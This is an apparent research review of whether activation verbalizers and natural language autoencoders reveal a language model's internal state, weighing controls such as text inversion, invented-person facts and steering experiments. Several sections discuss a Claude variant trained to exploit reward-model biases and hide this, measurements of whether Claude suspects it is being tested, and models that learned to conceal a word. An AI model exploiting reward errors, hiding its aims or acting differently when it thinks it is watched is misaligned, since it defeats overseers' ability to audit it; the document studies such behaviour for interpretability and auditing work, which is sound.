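| The target model's own processing | The target model has recalled or worked out Alice's country, and the activation holds it. | Teach the target model facts that neither the text nor the verbalizer contains. |
| The input text | The verbalizer recovers the sentence, which mentions Dublin. | Ask the same question of a model that gets the text but no activation. |
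| The verbalizer's own knowledge | The verbalizer recovers only Alice's name and already knows who she is. | Use a target model that doesn't know the answer, or that has learned a different one. |
| The question | The researcher asked, "Is Alice Irish?" | Reword the question, or suggest a wrong answer. |

These sources can combine. A verbalizer might recover Alice's surname from the activation and infer the country from learned associations between surnames and countries. Most of the controls come from Li and colleagues, whose results are the main reason to doubt that verbalizers convey privileged information.

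### Answering from the text alone

Li and colleagues started with questions about simple facts that earlier researchers had used to show that verbalizers work. For example, the target model reads a passage that mentions the United States, and the verbalizer has to answer "dollar" when asked for the country's currency. Other questions cover a dish's origin, an athlete's sport or position, a product's maker, and a star's constellation. An answer counted as correct if the right word appeared anywhere in the first 20 tokens.

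The target model and the verbalizer were both versions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. A verbalizer trained with Pan and colleagues' LatentQA method scored 0.64 on average, the same as an ordinary copy of Llama that was given the passage and the question but no activations. The untrained Patchscopes procedure scored 0.38, even though it had 32 tries at each question, one for every layer that could receive the activation. With Ministral-8B, the trained verbalizer scored 0.61 and the text-only model scored 0.68.

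The averages for Llama are equal, but scores on some tasks differ. The trained verbalizer did significantly better on athletes' sports (0.84 against 0.76) and positions (0.66 against 0.59), and significantly worse on the origins of dishes (0.45 against 0.58). Some of its better results may be due to the scoring, because an ordinary chat model can use up 20 tokens before it gets to the answer.

Li and colleagues seem right to conclude that these questions don't require privileged information, but the verbalizer may still have used information from the target model. All three models started from the same weights, so they encode roughly the same facts. A verbalizer that read "dollar" in the activation would score about the same as one that read only "United States" and supplied the currency from its own weights. The test can't distinguish them, so earlier successes on it weren't good evidence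 that verbalizers read the answers from activations.

Tests of NLAs have a similar limitation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used five tasks to track whether readouts become more informative during training. They acknowledge that a model given the full text would probably do well on all five, and they use the tasks only to compare NLAs with one another.

### Recovering the text from the activation

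A verbalizer can only answer from the text if it can recover the text from the activations, which is called text inversion. To see how much was recoverable, Li and colleagues trained a separate model on 8.8 million passages to write out a text from its activations. When this inverter got the layer-15 activations for every token, it reproduced the text almost word for word, scoring 95 out of 100 on BLEU, a measure of how closely two texts match. The researchers then gave the recovered text to an ordinary copy of Llama and asked it the same factual questions. Its scores on the six categories again averaged 0.64.

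A single activation gave much poorer copies, with a BLEU score of 13 at best.

| What the text mentioned | What the inverter wrote instead |
|---|---|
| An American release date of 2 May 2003 | 23 September 2003 |
| A team's move to Pizza Hut Park | A move to the Emirates Stadium |
| The sister of Percy and Eric Snow | The sister of Michael and Joe Swan |

NLAs make the same kind of error, getting the theme right and the names wrong. The inverter had no instructions to describe anyone's thoughts, so a verbalizer could make such errors just by recovering the text badly. Using even these flawed copies, an ordinary model answered about 31 per cent of the questions, compared with about 10 per cent for Patchscopes with one activation and one try.

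The training of activation oracles particularly encourages them to rely on inversion. It consists mostly of predicting the tokens near an activation, so the oracles can answer a question by paraphrasing nearby text. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* attributes many of the apparent successes of the public Qwen3 oracles to such paraphrasing.

NLAs invert the text to some extent too. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that readouts sometimes quote whole sentences from the text. Full inversion isn't possible in their set-up, because readouts are under 500 tokens and the activations come from longer texts. Bazzani and Mossing saw much more copying when they gave an NLA the activations from twelve consecutive positions. Its readouts repeated 11.2 consecutive tokens of the text on average, compared with 2.8 for an ordinary NLA. They also trained a reconstructor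 on just the last twelve tokens of the text, with no readout. It reached an FVE of 0.64, compared with about 0.8 for the full NLA, so an NLA could get a respectable reconstruction score mostly by copying.

One way around the problem is to ask questions that the text doesn't answer. *Building Better Activation Oracles* describes training data in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 splits a target model's written reasoning in two and writes a question about the second part. The question should be hard to answer from the words of the first part but plausibly answerable from its activations. Replacing Pan and colleagues' questions with these raised an oracle's score on a new benchmark from 0.244 to 0.310, where 0 is chance.

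In the same work, an oracle beat a text-only model at explaining why Qwen3-8B was about to abandon a line of reasoning. With only the last activation, the original oracle scored 1.26 out of 5. With the last 50, it scored 2.10, higher than Qwen3-8B scored when given the full text and the same question. The oracle was specially trained to answer questions about a model and Qwen3-8B was not, which may explain part of the advantage. Still, an oracle relying on text inversion alone would not be expected to beat a model that had the full text.

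### Facts about invented people

To separate the target model's knowledge from the verbalizer's, Li and colleagues needed facts that only the target model had learned. They invented 72 people and gave each one a country and a favourite food, drink, sport, board game and kind of music. Other language models wrote 500 biographies and interviews for each person, and the researchers fine-tuned the target model on these texts. They called the dataset PersonaQA and made three versions.

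| Version | Example | Trained verbalizer | Text only |
|---|---|---|---|
| PersonaQA | Mohammad Aziz: Pakistan, Kashmiri chai, cricket | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| PersonaQA-Shuffled | Mohammad Aziz: France, pisco sour, skiing | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| PersonaQA-Fantasy | Gravos Brixuna: Veloria, High Mountain Martini, Zephyrball | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The scores are averages over the six attributes. In each test, the target model read only "My name is" and the person's name, and the verbalizer had to complete a phrase such as "The country of origin for x".

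In the first version, it was easy to guess from his name that Mohammad Aziz comes from Pakistan. Shuffling the facts made such guesses wrong, and the trained verbalizer's score fell sharply. Patchscopes still got 24 per cent of the favourite sports and 27 per cent of the board games right, but an ordinary model given the same number of tries and no activations got 19 per cent of each. When the people and facts were entirely invented, every method scored zero.

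Li and colleagues then compared the answers from the shuffled version with the original facts. The target model had learned, for example, that Mohammad Aziz comes from France. The verbalizer gave the country the target model had learned in 3 per cent of cases and the original, stereotypical country in 94 per cent. They conclude that the verbalizer was answering from its own knowledge.

The stereotype could also have come from the target model, however. It started from the same pretrained weights, so it probably associated the name with Pakistan before anyone taught it about France. The activation might still have contained that association, in which case "Pakistan" would be a grounded report that contradicted the new training. The test can't rule this out because the two models' backgrounds are too similar.

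A reversed version of the test avoids the ambiguity. Li and colleagues trained the verbalizer on the fantasy facts and used an ordinary Llama as the target model. Since the target model had not been trained on these facts, a verbalizer that reported only the target model's knowledge would have scored zero. The verbalizer got between 12 and 45 per cent right, depending on the attribute. It evidently recovered something about the name and supplied the rest from its own training. A researcher who didn't know how the models had been trained would have mistaken those answers for the target model's knowledge.

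Using a verbalizer from a different model family would make such overlaps in knowledge less likely. Li and colleagues trained Ministral to read Llama's activations, but it scored zero on currencies and answered "Japan" when the text was about paella in the Balearic Islands. They say inadequate training may be the cause. Zhao and colleagues had more success with text inversion, where an inverter built from Qwen3-4B read Llama-3.1-8B slightly better than one built from Llama itself. So one model can learn to recover text from another's activations, but this doesn't show that it can recover what the other model knows.

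### Were the facts there to read?

The zero scores on PersonaQA-Fantasy count against verbalizers only if the activations contained the answers. The target model had certainly learned many of the facts. When completing sentences about the invented people, it gave the right country 86 per cent of the time and the right board game 50 per cent. But this shows only that the facts were in its weights and that it could retrieve them when a prompt required them. The text "My name is Gravos Brixuna" doesn't require a favourite sport, and a model may not retrieve one until a prompt does.

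A linear probe offers a partial check. Anthropic notes that simple tools are more likely than an oracle to extract only what is already present, because they can do little reasoning themselves. Li and colleagues used a larger fantasy dataset of 200 people, with at most ten possible answers per attribute, and trained probes on 160 of the people and tested them on the other 40. The probes got between 18 and 38 per cent right, averaging about 25 per cent, while guessing evenly among ten answers would give 10 per cent.

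So the activations probably contained some of the facts, but not in a form that was easy to read. The probes may also have been poor, since they were trained on only 160 people and each activation contains 4,096 numbers. The target model gave the right country for only 20 per cent of the people in this larger dataset, but it was right 78 to 97 per cent of the time on the other attributes, so it could supply far more of the facts than the probes could find in its activations. If most of those facts couldn't be read from the activations, a low score from a verbalizer would be weak evidence that it didn't use the activation. There is no probe result for the original fantasy dataset, where the verbalizers scored zero.

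In another experiment with the larger dataset, the verbalizer was trained on the facts about the 160 people and then got 15 to 33 per cent right on the other 40, about as well as the probes. Li and colleagues take this as a sign that a verbalizer succeeds only when its knowledge overlaps with the target model's. But the verbalizer had learned the invented world's vocabulary without learning the facts about those 40 people. The vocabulary might have let it guess from a short list of possible answers, or put into words something it could already read in the activations.

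Vocabulary could also have contributed to the zeros. A verbalizer got a point for Gravos Brixuna's favourite sport only if it wrote "Zephyrball", a word it had never seen. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) treats the presence of a concept in an activation and an oracle's ability to name it as separate things to measure. Scoring by exact words would miss an oracle that gives the right word a fairly high probability, or produces a close associate, without writing the word itself.

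All these experiments used models with about 8 billion parameters, and larger models may store facts differently or make better verbalizers. Li and colleagues suggest a better test would use questions that the target model and the verbalizer answer differently when given the same text. If the verbalizer changes its answer when it receives the target model's activations, it is probably using them.

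### Answers suggested by the question

Li and colleagues also varied the wording of their factual questions. Four harmless rewordings lowered the trained verbalizer's score by only 0.044 on average, but some effects were much larger. Asking for "the birthplace of" a dish instead of its "birthplace of origin" lowered the score on dishes by as much as 60 per cent.

Suggesting a wrong answer did more damage. In one example, the text was about the New Zealand fifty-cent coin. The verbalizer corrected a tentative suggestion of the forint to the New Zealand dollar, but when told that the currency must be the shekel, it answered that it was "indeed the Shekel". The activations were the same both times, so the difference must come from the question.

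Yes/no questions add another bias. *Building Better Activation Oracles* reports that oracles built from Qwen tend to answer "No" whatever the question. On a test of whether a model's reasoning was sycophantic (trying to please the user), the original oracle was right half the time, which is no better than chance. But it gave "Yes" a higher probability relative to "No" when the correct answer was yes. Ranking the cases by this relative probability gave a score of 0.83, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In signal detection terms, the oracle had reasonable sensitivity but a badly placed criterion. A researcher who counted only its answers would have concluded that it couldn't read the activation.

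NLAs avoid this problem because they get no question, but the text and the verbalizer's own knowledge remain as possible sources.

### Mathematics in a single pass

A verbalizer would be most useful if it could report reasoning that a model never writes down. Oak Hu and Ryan Greenblatt tested whether verbalizers can do this in 2026, using about 900 competition problems, mostly written for American middle schools. The target models had to answer immediately, so they had to do any working in a single pass through their layers. Hu and Greenblatt ran Anthropic's public NLAs at the last position before the answer and had Claude Opus 4.7 grade how much of the working each readout revealed.

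Gemma-3-27B solved 15 per cent of the problems and Llama-3.3-70B solved 18 per cent. When a model has no method for solving a problem, there is little reasoning for a readout to describe, so the researchers concentrated on the 123 easiest problems, of which each model solved 45. Some readouts looked impressive. For a problem that asked for the slope of the line through (6, 9) and (−1, −5), Gemma's readout included the slope formula, the intermediate value 14/7 and the answer, 2.

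A few readouts also seemed to explain mistakes. In another problem, Gemma had to find the smallest positive whole number $n$ for which $2^n + 1$ and $2^n - 1$ are both composite, meaning not prime. The answer is 6, but Gemma answered 561, which is the smallest Carmichael number (a composite number that passes a common test for primes). The readout mentioned Carmichael numbers and described a search for the smallest "pseudoprime".

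The problem and the wrong answer are enough to suggest this confusion, so the readout may not be a direct view of it. Claude Opus 4.7 easily guessed the same mistake without seeing the readout. When Hu and Greenblatt gave Gemma the problem and the answer and had it make up readouts, it mentioned Carmichael numbers in three out of ten. They then compared Opus's guesses with and without the readouts across Gemma's errors, and all three judges rated the two guesses as definitely the same in 61 per cent of cases. Only two of the 763 readouts for wrong answers, including this one, pointed at all clearly to a particular mistake.

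Hu and Greenblatt therefore could not rule out that the verbalizer recovers a rough idea of the problem and the answer, then invents the steps between them. Reconstruction scores didn't help, because the real readouts reconstructed the activations no better than invented ones plausibly could.

One reason to think that some of the working was real is that the readouts usually captured the type of problem but lost its numbers. A verbalizer that had not recovered the coordinates of the two points could hardly have calculated 14/7 from them, so it may have read that value from the activation. But as Hu and Greenblatt point out, the verbalizer may recover more of the problem than it writes down.

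Gemma may also not have computed its answer by the layer the NLA reads, in which case even a perfect verbalizer could not have reported it. Linear probes trained on a small amount of data could predict the first token of the answer about 80 per cent of the time from the last layer, but at the NLA's layer they did no better than guessing "1" every time.

Hu and Greenblatt also tried an activation oracle for Qwen3-8B. Its answers were less noisy than the NLAs' readouts, but some clearly came from the oracle's own problem-solving ability. When given activations from the words of a problem, it wrote out a solution even if the target model had got that problem completely wrong. In other cases it gave a coherent solution to a different problem, sometimes one with the same answer. One of these solutions got the top grade for coherence.

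Bazzani and Mossing use a similar mathematics test, in which a judge sees the problem and the model's answer and decides whether a readout names a plausible method. A verbalizer could pass by naming the usual method for that type of problem. Scores on this test improved early in NLA training and then fell, although reconstruction kept improving. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that information about the method may not help enough with reconstructing the activation, so longer training replaces it with information that helps more.

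### Evidence that verbalizers read the target model

*Activation Oracles* includes a direct reply to the PersonaQA results. The original dataset wasn't public, so the researchers built a shuffled version with 100 invented people and fine-tuned several target models on it. They trained the oracles only on activations from the models as they were before fine-tuning, so neither the prompt nor the oracle contained the facts.

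On the open models, an untrained verbalizer answered about 5 per cent of the open-ended questions correctly, and the fully trained oracle about 14 per cent. On Claude Haiku 3.5, the fully trained oracle answered 35 per cent correctly, although oracles with less varied training did about as well. These scores are low, but shuffling rules out guesses based on names, and the untrained verbalizer's score shows roughly how well other guesses can do. *Activation Oracles* also warns that the target models' own knowledge was brittle. They answered more than 80 per cent of open-ended questions correctly but did little better than chance on yes/no questions about the same facts.

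The Taboo game gives a clearer result. Neither the prompt nor the oracle's training revealed the secret word, yet the oracle named it 21 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent for the best earlier interpretability tool. Taboo may be a fairer test than PersonaQA because a model playing the game presumably has to represent the secret word, while a model reading someone's name doesn't need to represent anything about board games.

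Bazzani and Mossing looked instead for things that a model recognises but can't report when asked. They chose three facts about the writer of a text: a blogger's age group, the period when a book's author wrote, and the native language of someone writing in English. They removed texts that stated or directly implied the answer. Qwen3-8B then judged each fact once from the text and once from an NLA's readouts of Qwen3-8B's own activations at four to eight random positions. They tried 32 wordings of the question, and Qwen3-8B did better from the readouts with almost all of them.

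Text inversion can't easily explain this, because even a perfect copy of the text would only have given Qwen3-8B the text it already had. The wording of the question can't easily explain it either, since the comparison held across nearly all of the 32 versions. Most likely, Qwen3-8B's activations represent something about the writer that the model doesn't use when asked directly. That would be privileged information about Qwen3-8B by Li and colleagues' definition, at least if no other prompt could elicit it.

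However, the verbalizer may have made some of these inferences itself. It began as a copy of Qwen3-8B and learned to imitate Claude Sonnet 4.6's comments on texts, and Claude may be much better than Qwen at noticing that a passage sounds Victorian. A stricter comparison would train another copy of Qwen3-8B to write the same sort of comments from the text alone, and test whether those comments helped as much as the readouts.

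The result also depends on which model reads the text. Claude Opus 4.8 judged all three attributes much better from the text alone than Qwen3-8B did, so the text contained clues that a stronger model could find. Bazzani and Mossing say that for a target model as capable as Opus, researchers would need to choose attributes that the model can't reliably report.

### The audit of a hidden objective

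The most realistic evidence comes from the audit of the Claude Haiku 3.5 variant with a hidden motive. The variant was first trained on invented documents about an Oxford study of reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. The study listed 52 supposed biases in these models, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate. Further training taught the variant to exploit 47 of them and to hide this. To succeed, the auditor had to discover that the variant knew its odd habits exploited known errors in reward models.

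Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained the NLA on general text that included none of the invented documents. In a typical success, the auditor got the model to add chocolate to a recipe, read the activations, and found readouts that connected the habit with reward-model bias. Some readouts mentioned the Oxford study, even when the prompt was as general as "What is your hidden goal?"

The name of a made-up study can't have come from the text, but it could have come from the verbalizer. The researchers started the NLA from the audited model, which, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge, had already been trained on the invented documents. A verbalizer that recovered only "chocolate in a recipe" from the activation might have added the study from its own weights, much as the verbalizer in the reversed PersonaQA test supplied facts that were absent from the target model.

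The sparse autoencoder in the audit was trained on the same general text but did not start from the audited model's weights, so it had no stored knowledge of the documents. This difference may explain part of the NLA's advantage over it.

The source may not matter much for the auditor's purpose. The verbalizer inherited its knowledge of the study from the audited model, so a readout that names the study reveals something true about what that model learned. The source matters more if someone wants to know whether the model was thinking about reward models when it added the chocolate.

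A difference between layers suggests that the activations contributed to the readouts. Readouts from NLAs trained on a later layer of the same model mentioned particular biases but not reward models. Earlier research had also found features for reward-model bias around the middle of the model but not at later layers. If the later-layer NLAs also started from the audited model, their verbalizers began with the same knowledge of the study, and that knowledge alone would not explain why only the middle-layer readouts mentioned reward models.

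A cleaner test would start the NLA from the original Haiku 3.5, which was not trained on the documents. The activation oracles worked across fine-tuned models in this way, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say that NLAs also seem to transfer between versions of a model, though they have not studied this carefully. A verbalizer that starts from the audited model may also inherit its tendency to hide information, along with its knowledge. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* describes oracles built on models that had learned to hide a word, and these oracles rarely recovered it.

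## Does the report change when the internal state changes?

Psychologists have shown that healthy people sometimes invent reasons for their own behaviour, using experiments that control the real cause. In one experiment that Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described in 1977, people compared identical pairs of stockings laid out in a row and chose the best. They tended to choose from the right-hand end. When asked why, they cited the pair's quality, which couldn't have been the reason, and denied that its position had mattered. Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often work out why they did something from general ideas about what makes people act. An outside observer who knows only the situation will often give the same reasons.

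In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues used a conjuring trick to study what they called choice blindness. Participants looked at two photographs of faces and pointed to the one they found more attractive. The experimenter then handed them the chosen photograph, or on some trials secretly handed them the other one, and asked them to explain their choice. Participants missed most of the swaps and explained a choice they had never made. Some mentioned a feature, such as earrings, that only the rejected face had, which can't have been why they chose the other face. A vaguer reason, such as a friendly look, might have been true of both faces, so researchers can identify an invented reason this way only when it is specific. Otherwise, the explanations people gave after a swap resembled those they gave for their real choices.

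Split-brain patients provide the closest parallel to a verbalizer. To treat these patients' epilepsy, surgeons had cut the main connection between the two halves of the brain, so an experimenter could show a picture to only one half. In a well-known case, the half that controls speech saw a chicken's claw and the other half saw a snowy scene. The patient's left hand, which the non-speaking half controls, pointed to a picture of a shovel. The patient explained that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed. The speaking half had seen the hand move but not the snow, and it gave a sensible reason for an action that the other half had started.

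None of these reports depends on a faulty memory, so they count as confabulation only under the broader, epistemic concept. The experimenter controls the cause and checks whether the explanation reflects it. Researchers can apply the same method to a language model by altering an activation and checking whether the readout changes. They can also edit the readout, convert the edited version back into an activation, and see whether the model behaves differently.

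### Injecting a concept

The simplest way to control an activation is to add something to it. Jack Lindsey's *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025) tests what models report about themselves by adding a vector that represents a concept to a model's activations and asking the model whether it notices anything. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues summarise the result as showing that models can sometimes report what was injected. These self-reports are hard to interpret because a vector for "ocean" may simply push the model to talk about the ocean.

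Bazzani and Mossing adapted the test for NLAs, using 58 of Lindsey's concepts. They built a vector for each concept from 64 pairs of passages written by Claude Opus 4.8. They added the vector to Qwen3-8B's activations at layer 12 while the model processed ordinary documents, let the remaining layers run, and gave the resulting activations to the NLA. A judge then decided whether the readout mentioned the concept or drifted towards it. They sensibly left out xylophones, because that vector didn't make Qwen produce text about xylophones, and a readout can't be expected to mention a concept that the injection failed to convey.

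Bazzani and Mossing trained their ordinary NLA only on layer 24, but its readouts mentioned the injected concept more reliably when they gave it activations from layer 12 or 18. A concept can therefore be present in the model but missing from the readout because the NLA was given the wrong layer. An NLA that received many layers at once did better, though Bazzani and Mossing say this is unsurprising when the concept is injected at an early layer.

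Sensitivity to injected concepts improved for most of the training run, but it fell after a short final phase in which a judge rewarded true claims and penalised false ones. The judge checked claims against the text and its likely continuations. An injected concept appears in neither, so training for accuracy about the text may have made readouts less sensitive to the internal state by teaching the verbalizer to omit concepts that are in the activation but not in the text.

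A successful injection shows that the verbalizer can pick up a concept that the text doesn't contain, which rules out text inversion as the source. But the injected signal is artificial and strong: at the standard strength, the added vector is as long as a typical activation at that layer. A model's own unspoken suspicion might be much fainter. The hit rate also needs to be compared with a false-alarm rate, because readouts will sometimes mention a common concept such as music when nobody has injected it.

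### Swapping one state for another

Researchers can avoid artificial signals by swapping two activations that the model produced itself. Gong, Huang and Wang (2026) did this in *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* with a method they call Concept Lens. It lists candidate phrases and ranks them by how well each matches an activation. Because it doesn't write free text, it isn't a verbalizer in the full sense.

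The test used sentences that require an unstated intermediate step. One prompts the model for the name of the boundary around an object whose gravity can trap light. To answer "event horizon", the model presumably has to represent a black hole, which the sentence never names. Concept Lens finds candidates by taking likely first words from the activation, such as "black", and having the model complete them with the sentence in its context. The sentence alone could therefore suggest "black hole", even if the activation didn't encode it.

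To check for this, Gong and colleagues paired sentences that ask for the same kind of fact about different concepts. They merged the two lists of candidates and changed only the activation, keeping the merged list and each candidate's representation fixed. With the sentence's own activation, the right concept ranked in the top ten for 61 to 88 per cent of sentences, depending on which of five models they used. With the partner's activation, the figure fell to between 1 and 11 per cent. The merged lists had at most 50 entries, so a random order would have put the right concept in the top ten at least 20 per cent of the time. The partner's activation evidently pushed its own candidates up the list and the original concept down.

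That is strong evidence that the ranking depends on the activation, but weaker evidence that the activation identifies the exact concept. Even with the correct activation, the right concept came first only 5 to 13 per cent of the time. When the choice was between only the two paired concepts, the method favoured the right one in 93 to 99 per cent of cases. An activation can contain enough information to distinguish a black hole from something quite different, but not enough to choose between several related phrases. Gong and colleagues kept only pairs where the method had already proposed both concepts, so the figures don't measure how often it works from start to finish.

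An NLA samples its words at random, so two readouts of the same activation will differ. A swap has therefore had an effect only if the readouts differ more than they do across repeated runs on one activation. Familiar word associations can also override the information in the activation, as happened in work on Patchscopes that Gong and colleagues cite.

### Changing whether Claude thinks it is being tested

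Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed the circumstances in ways that should make Claude Opus 4.6 more or less suspicious that it was being tested, then checked whether the readouts changed in the same direction. They used this method because researchers cannot inject "the belief that this is a test" as confidently as they can inject "ocean", and there is no list of candidates to rank. For each transcript, they took the activations at 50 random tokens of the model's response. They counted the transcript as showing awareness if a grader found that any of the 50 readouts referred to a test. Two of the researchers graded 186 readouts by hand and agreed with the grader on 97 per cent.

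They first compared tests with real use. The grader flagged two of 50 internal coding sessions, and both were conversations about designing evaluations. They treated that 4 per cent as background noise and found rates above 5 per cent on 10 of 16 evaluations. On seven of those ten, the model never wrote that it suspected a test.

Next they steered the model by adding or subtracting a vector at every layer. The vector was the difference between activations for a prompt stating that the model was being tested and activations for a matched prompt that didn't. On all six evaluations they tried, adding the vector raised measured awareness and subtracting it lowered it. They also reanalysed nine evaluations from an earlier audit, which had only subtracted the vector. On six of these, there was almost no measured awareness before steering. On the other three, it fell steadily as the steering got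 stronger.

Finally, the researchers had Claude rewrite the prompts of eleven evaluations to look more like real requests. For example, a chemistry exam question became a message from someone who wanted help interpreting a measurement they had just made in the lab. Measured awareness was the same or lower after the rewrite on all eleven, though several of the differences were small enough to be noise.

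Each of these comparisons has an alternative explanation if taken alone. A verbalizer that recovered only the format of an exam question might infer "evaluation" by itself, and it would stop doing so when someone rewrote the question. That could explain the results for real use and for the rewritten prompts, but it can't easily explain the steering results, since the prompts stayed the same. However, steering put a "being tested" vector directly into the layer that the NLA reads, so those readouts may only show that the NLA can detect an injected concept. Together, the results make it likely that the readouts contain information about Claude's suspicion, but they don't rule out that the verbalizer also adds some mentions of suspicion that the activations don't support.

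Fraser-Taliente and colleagues claim only that the measure moves in the right direction, not that it is calibrated, so a reading of 20 per cent doesn't necessarily correspond to a definite level of belief. The numbers also depend heavily on the rule for counting. Suppose a transcript is flagged if any readout mentions a test, and each readout has an independent 0.1 per cent chance of doing so by mistake. With 50 readouts, about 5 per cent of transcripts will be flagged by mistake. If the chance is 1 per cent, about 40 per cent will be. Sampling 200 tokens instead of 50 would raise both figures, even if Claude's beliefs stayed the same.

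In the blackmail scenario, the error went in the other direction, with the model writing that it suspected a test more often than the readouts indicated. The readouts covered only 50 tokens of a response several thousand tokens long, so they could easily have missed the relevant passage. But even the readouts for tokens right next to the written suspicion didn't mention it. A low reading is therefore poor evidence that a model doesn't suspect a test, and it makes sense to compare readings only between conditions measured the same way.

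Researchers could also ask the model afterwards whether the transcript came from a test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues object that the model might then put together clues it had not combined while acting, much as Nisbett and Wilson thought people do. They speculate that a verbalizer is less able to do this because it sees only one activation. That does give it less to reason from, but the earlier experiments on invented people showed that a verbalizer can infer a lot from a name.

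### Editing the readout and watching the model

The other kind of experiment starts from the readout. In the carrot couplet, the NLA's readout suggested that Opus 4.6 was planning to rhyme with "rabbit". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues rewrote the readout, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" throughout. They ran the original text $z$ and the edited text $z'$ through the reconstructor and took the difference,

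$$\Delta = \mathrm{AR}(z') - \mathrm{AR}(z), \qquad h \;\rightarrow\; h + \alpha\,\lVert h\rVert\,\frac{\Delta}{\lVert\Delta\rVert}.$$

The second formula adds this difference to the target model's activation $h$ at the line break, with $\alpha$ setting the strength. At strengths of 0.5 and above, the model stopped ending the couplet with "rabbit" and most often used "mouse" or "house", in roughly equal numbers.

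The steering worked only about half the time, and some completions were odd, such as one about "a mouse in a house of a cat". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that the plan may matter most at another layer, may be spread over several tokens, or may be poorly reconstructed. They also tried replacing the whole activation with the one reconstructed from the edited text. This had no effect on Opus 4.6, but it consistently produced "mouse" on Claude Haiku 3.5, where they used an NLA trained at the layer where earlier research had located the planning.

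One weakness is that the edited readout contains the words that the model then wrote, so the vector might make "mouse" more likely in any context without changing a plan. A second experiment avoids this problem. The system prompt contained a line of code that rewarded even numbers, and the user asked for a random odd number. Opus nearly always answered with an even number and never mentioned the reward. Without the line of code, it always gave an odd number.

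Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took readouts at the closing bracket of that line and changed "reward" to "penalty", so that a readout that described even numbers as rewarded now described them as penalised. They averaged the vectors from five readouts and added the result at that token. Opus gave odd numbers more often than with a random vector, and still always answered with a number. Because the edit didn't name the odd numbers Opus then gave, they conclude that the readout had captured a belief that affected the choice.

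That seems plausible, but a less specific change could also explain the result. Opus gives odd numbers when there is no reward, so a vector that only blurred the information about rewards would have the same effect as one that turned a reward into a penalty. The behaviour is also fragile. Changing the size of the reward in the prompt greatly changes how often Opus gives even numbers, and the effect doesn't seem to replicate on Anthropic's public interface.

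### What a control vector rules out

The study of Gemma on competition mathematics shows that a successful edit can be misleading. Gemma seemed to have confused one problem with another about Carmichael numbers, so the researchers edited the readout to refer to powers of two instead and steered with the difference. Gemma then gave the correct answer, which made it look as if they had found and repaired the mistake.

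They then tried the same thing on 65 problems where the readout suggested something that could be corrected. A problem's own vector fixed the answer in 11 cases, and a vector from another problem chosen at random fixed it in 10. The content of the edit apparently made no difference, and disturbing the activation was sometimes enough to make Gemma answer correctly.

A control vector should match the real one in everything except the content under test. A random vector of the same length tests whether any push of that size would have changed the behaviour. But most random directions carry little meaning for a model and may have little effect on it. A vector from another problem is a stronger control because it comes from the same reconstructor and the same kind of edit, so it is more likely to affect the model. If it works equally well, the effect doesn't depend on the particular words in the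 readout. The reward experiment used only random vectors for comparison. A stricter version would edit something else in the same readouts, such as a remark about formatting, and use the resulting difference as the control vector at the same strength.

A control matters more when fewer outcomes are possible. A random disturbance can easily turn an even number into an odd one, and evidently some wrong answers into right ones, but it is very unlikely to turn "rabbit" into "mouse". The rhyme experiment is therefore more convincing than its 50% success rate suggests, even though the words themselves appear in the edit.

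Gong and colleagues added the representation of the partner sentence's concept to the model's activations, predicting that a model asked about a black hole would move towards the partner's answer. That answer appeared among the ten most likely next tokens in 20 to 58 per cent of trials, compared with 2 to 5 per cent for control trials using random directions of the same size. Removing the original concept as well raised the range to 28 to 61 per cent. Removing the original concept without adding the new one suppressed the original answer but rarely produced the partner's. This difference between adding and removing a concept is expected if the representations carry particular concepts.

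Even a well-controlled edit tests the reconstructor more directly than the verbalizer, because the vector depends only on the two texts. A researcher could write "planning to rhyme with rabbit" without looking at any activation, change "rabbit" to "mouse", and get a vector that steers the model. Successful steering shows that the model's behaviour responds to the direction those words produce, but not that the original activation already represented a rabbit. The evidence for that comes from the verbalizer mentioning a rabbit before the model did.

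### Predicting what the model would have done

An explanation of a model's behaviour usually implies how the model would behave in other cases. If a model says eagles can fly because all birds can fly, it should also say that penguins can fly. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* used such follow-up questions to score the explanations that models like GPT-4 gave of their own answers. The explanations often led to wrong predictions of the models' answers to the follow-up questions, and more plausible-sounding explanations were no more accurate.

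Bazzani and Mossing apply the same principle in their test where a mark points to a wrong option. They kept 438 questions where the mark had caused Qwen3-8B's error, and 438 of matched difficulty where Qwen gave the same wrong answer with or without the mark. A judge read the NLA's readout at the final mark and estimated the probability that the mark had influenced Qwen. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a similar set-up earlier, but they asked whether the marks pointed to correct options, which is a fact about the text.

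The judge was also given 48 other readouts labelled as influenced or not. It could have scored well by learning some incidental difference between the two groups, even if none of the readouts contained a statement that the mark was the cause.

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, tested the same ability on behaviour that nobody had planted. They ran models on real user conversations and had Claude Opus 4.6 look for surprising responses, then edit the prompts to find out what caused them. In one case, Gemma-3-27B had to explain code containing a function called `randomNum(max, min)`. The function returns numbers from 2 to 11 when given 10 and 2, but Gemma said 2 to 9. It made this kind of mistake in 26 of 30 attempts. When Claude renamed the parameters "a" and "b", the mistake appeared in only 1 of 30, which showed that the original names had caused it.

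They turned these experiments into claims that a particular edit would change a particular behaviour. A claim counted as true if the edit had changed how often the behaviour occurred by at least 50 percentage points, and as false if the change was 15 points or less. Claude Opus 4.8 then judged each claim from the transcript, either alone or with an activation oracle, an NLA or a sparse autoencoder. It could read the activations but not alter them, because altering them would have come close to running the experiment.

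None of the tools helped separate true claims from false ones. On 1,294 claims about Gemma, every tool and setting changed the separation score by between −0.012 and +0.004, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, and none of these changes was distinguishable from zero. Results were similar for Qwen3-8B, and when GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro made the predictions.

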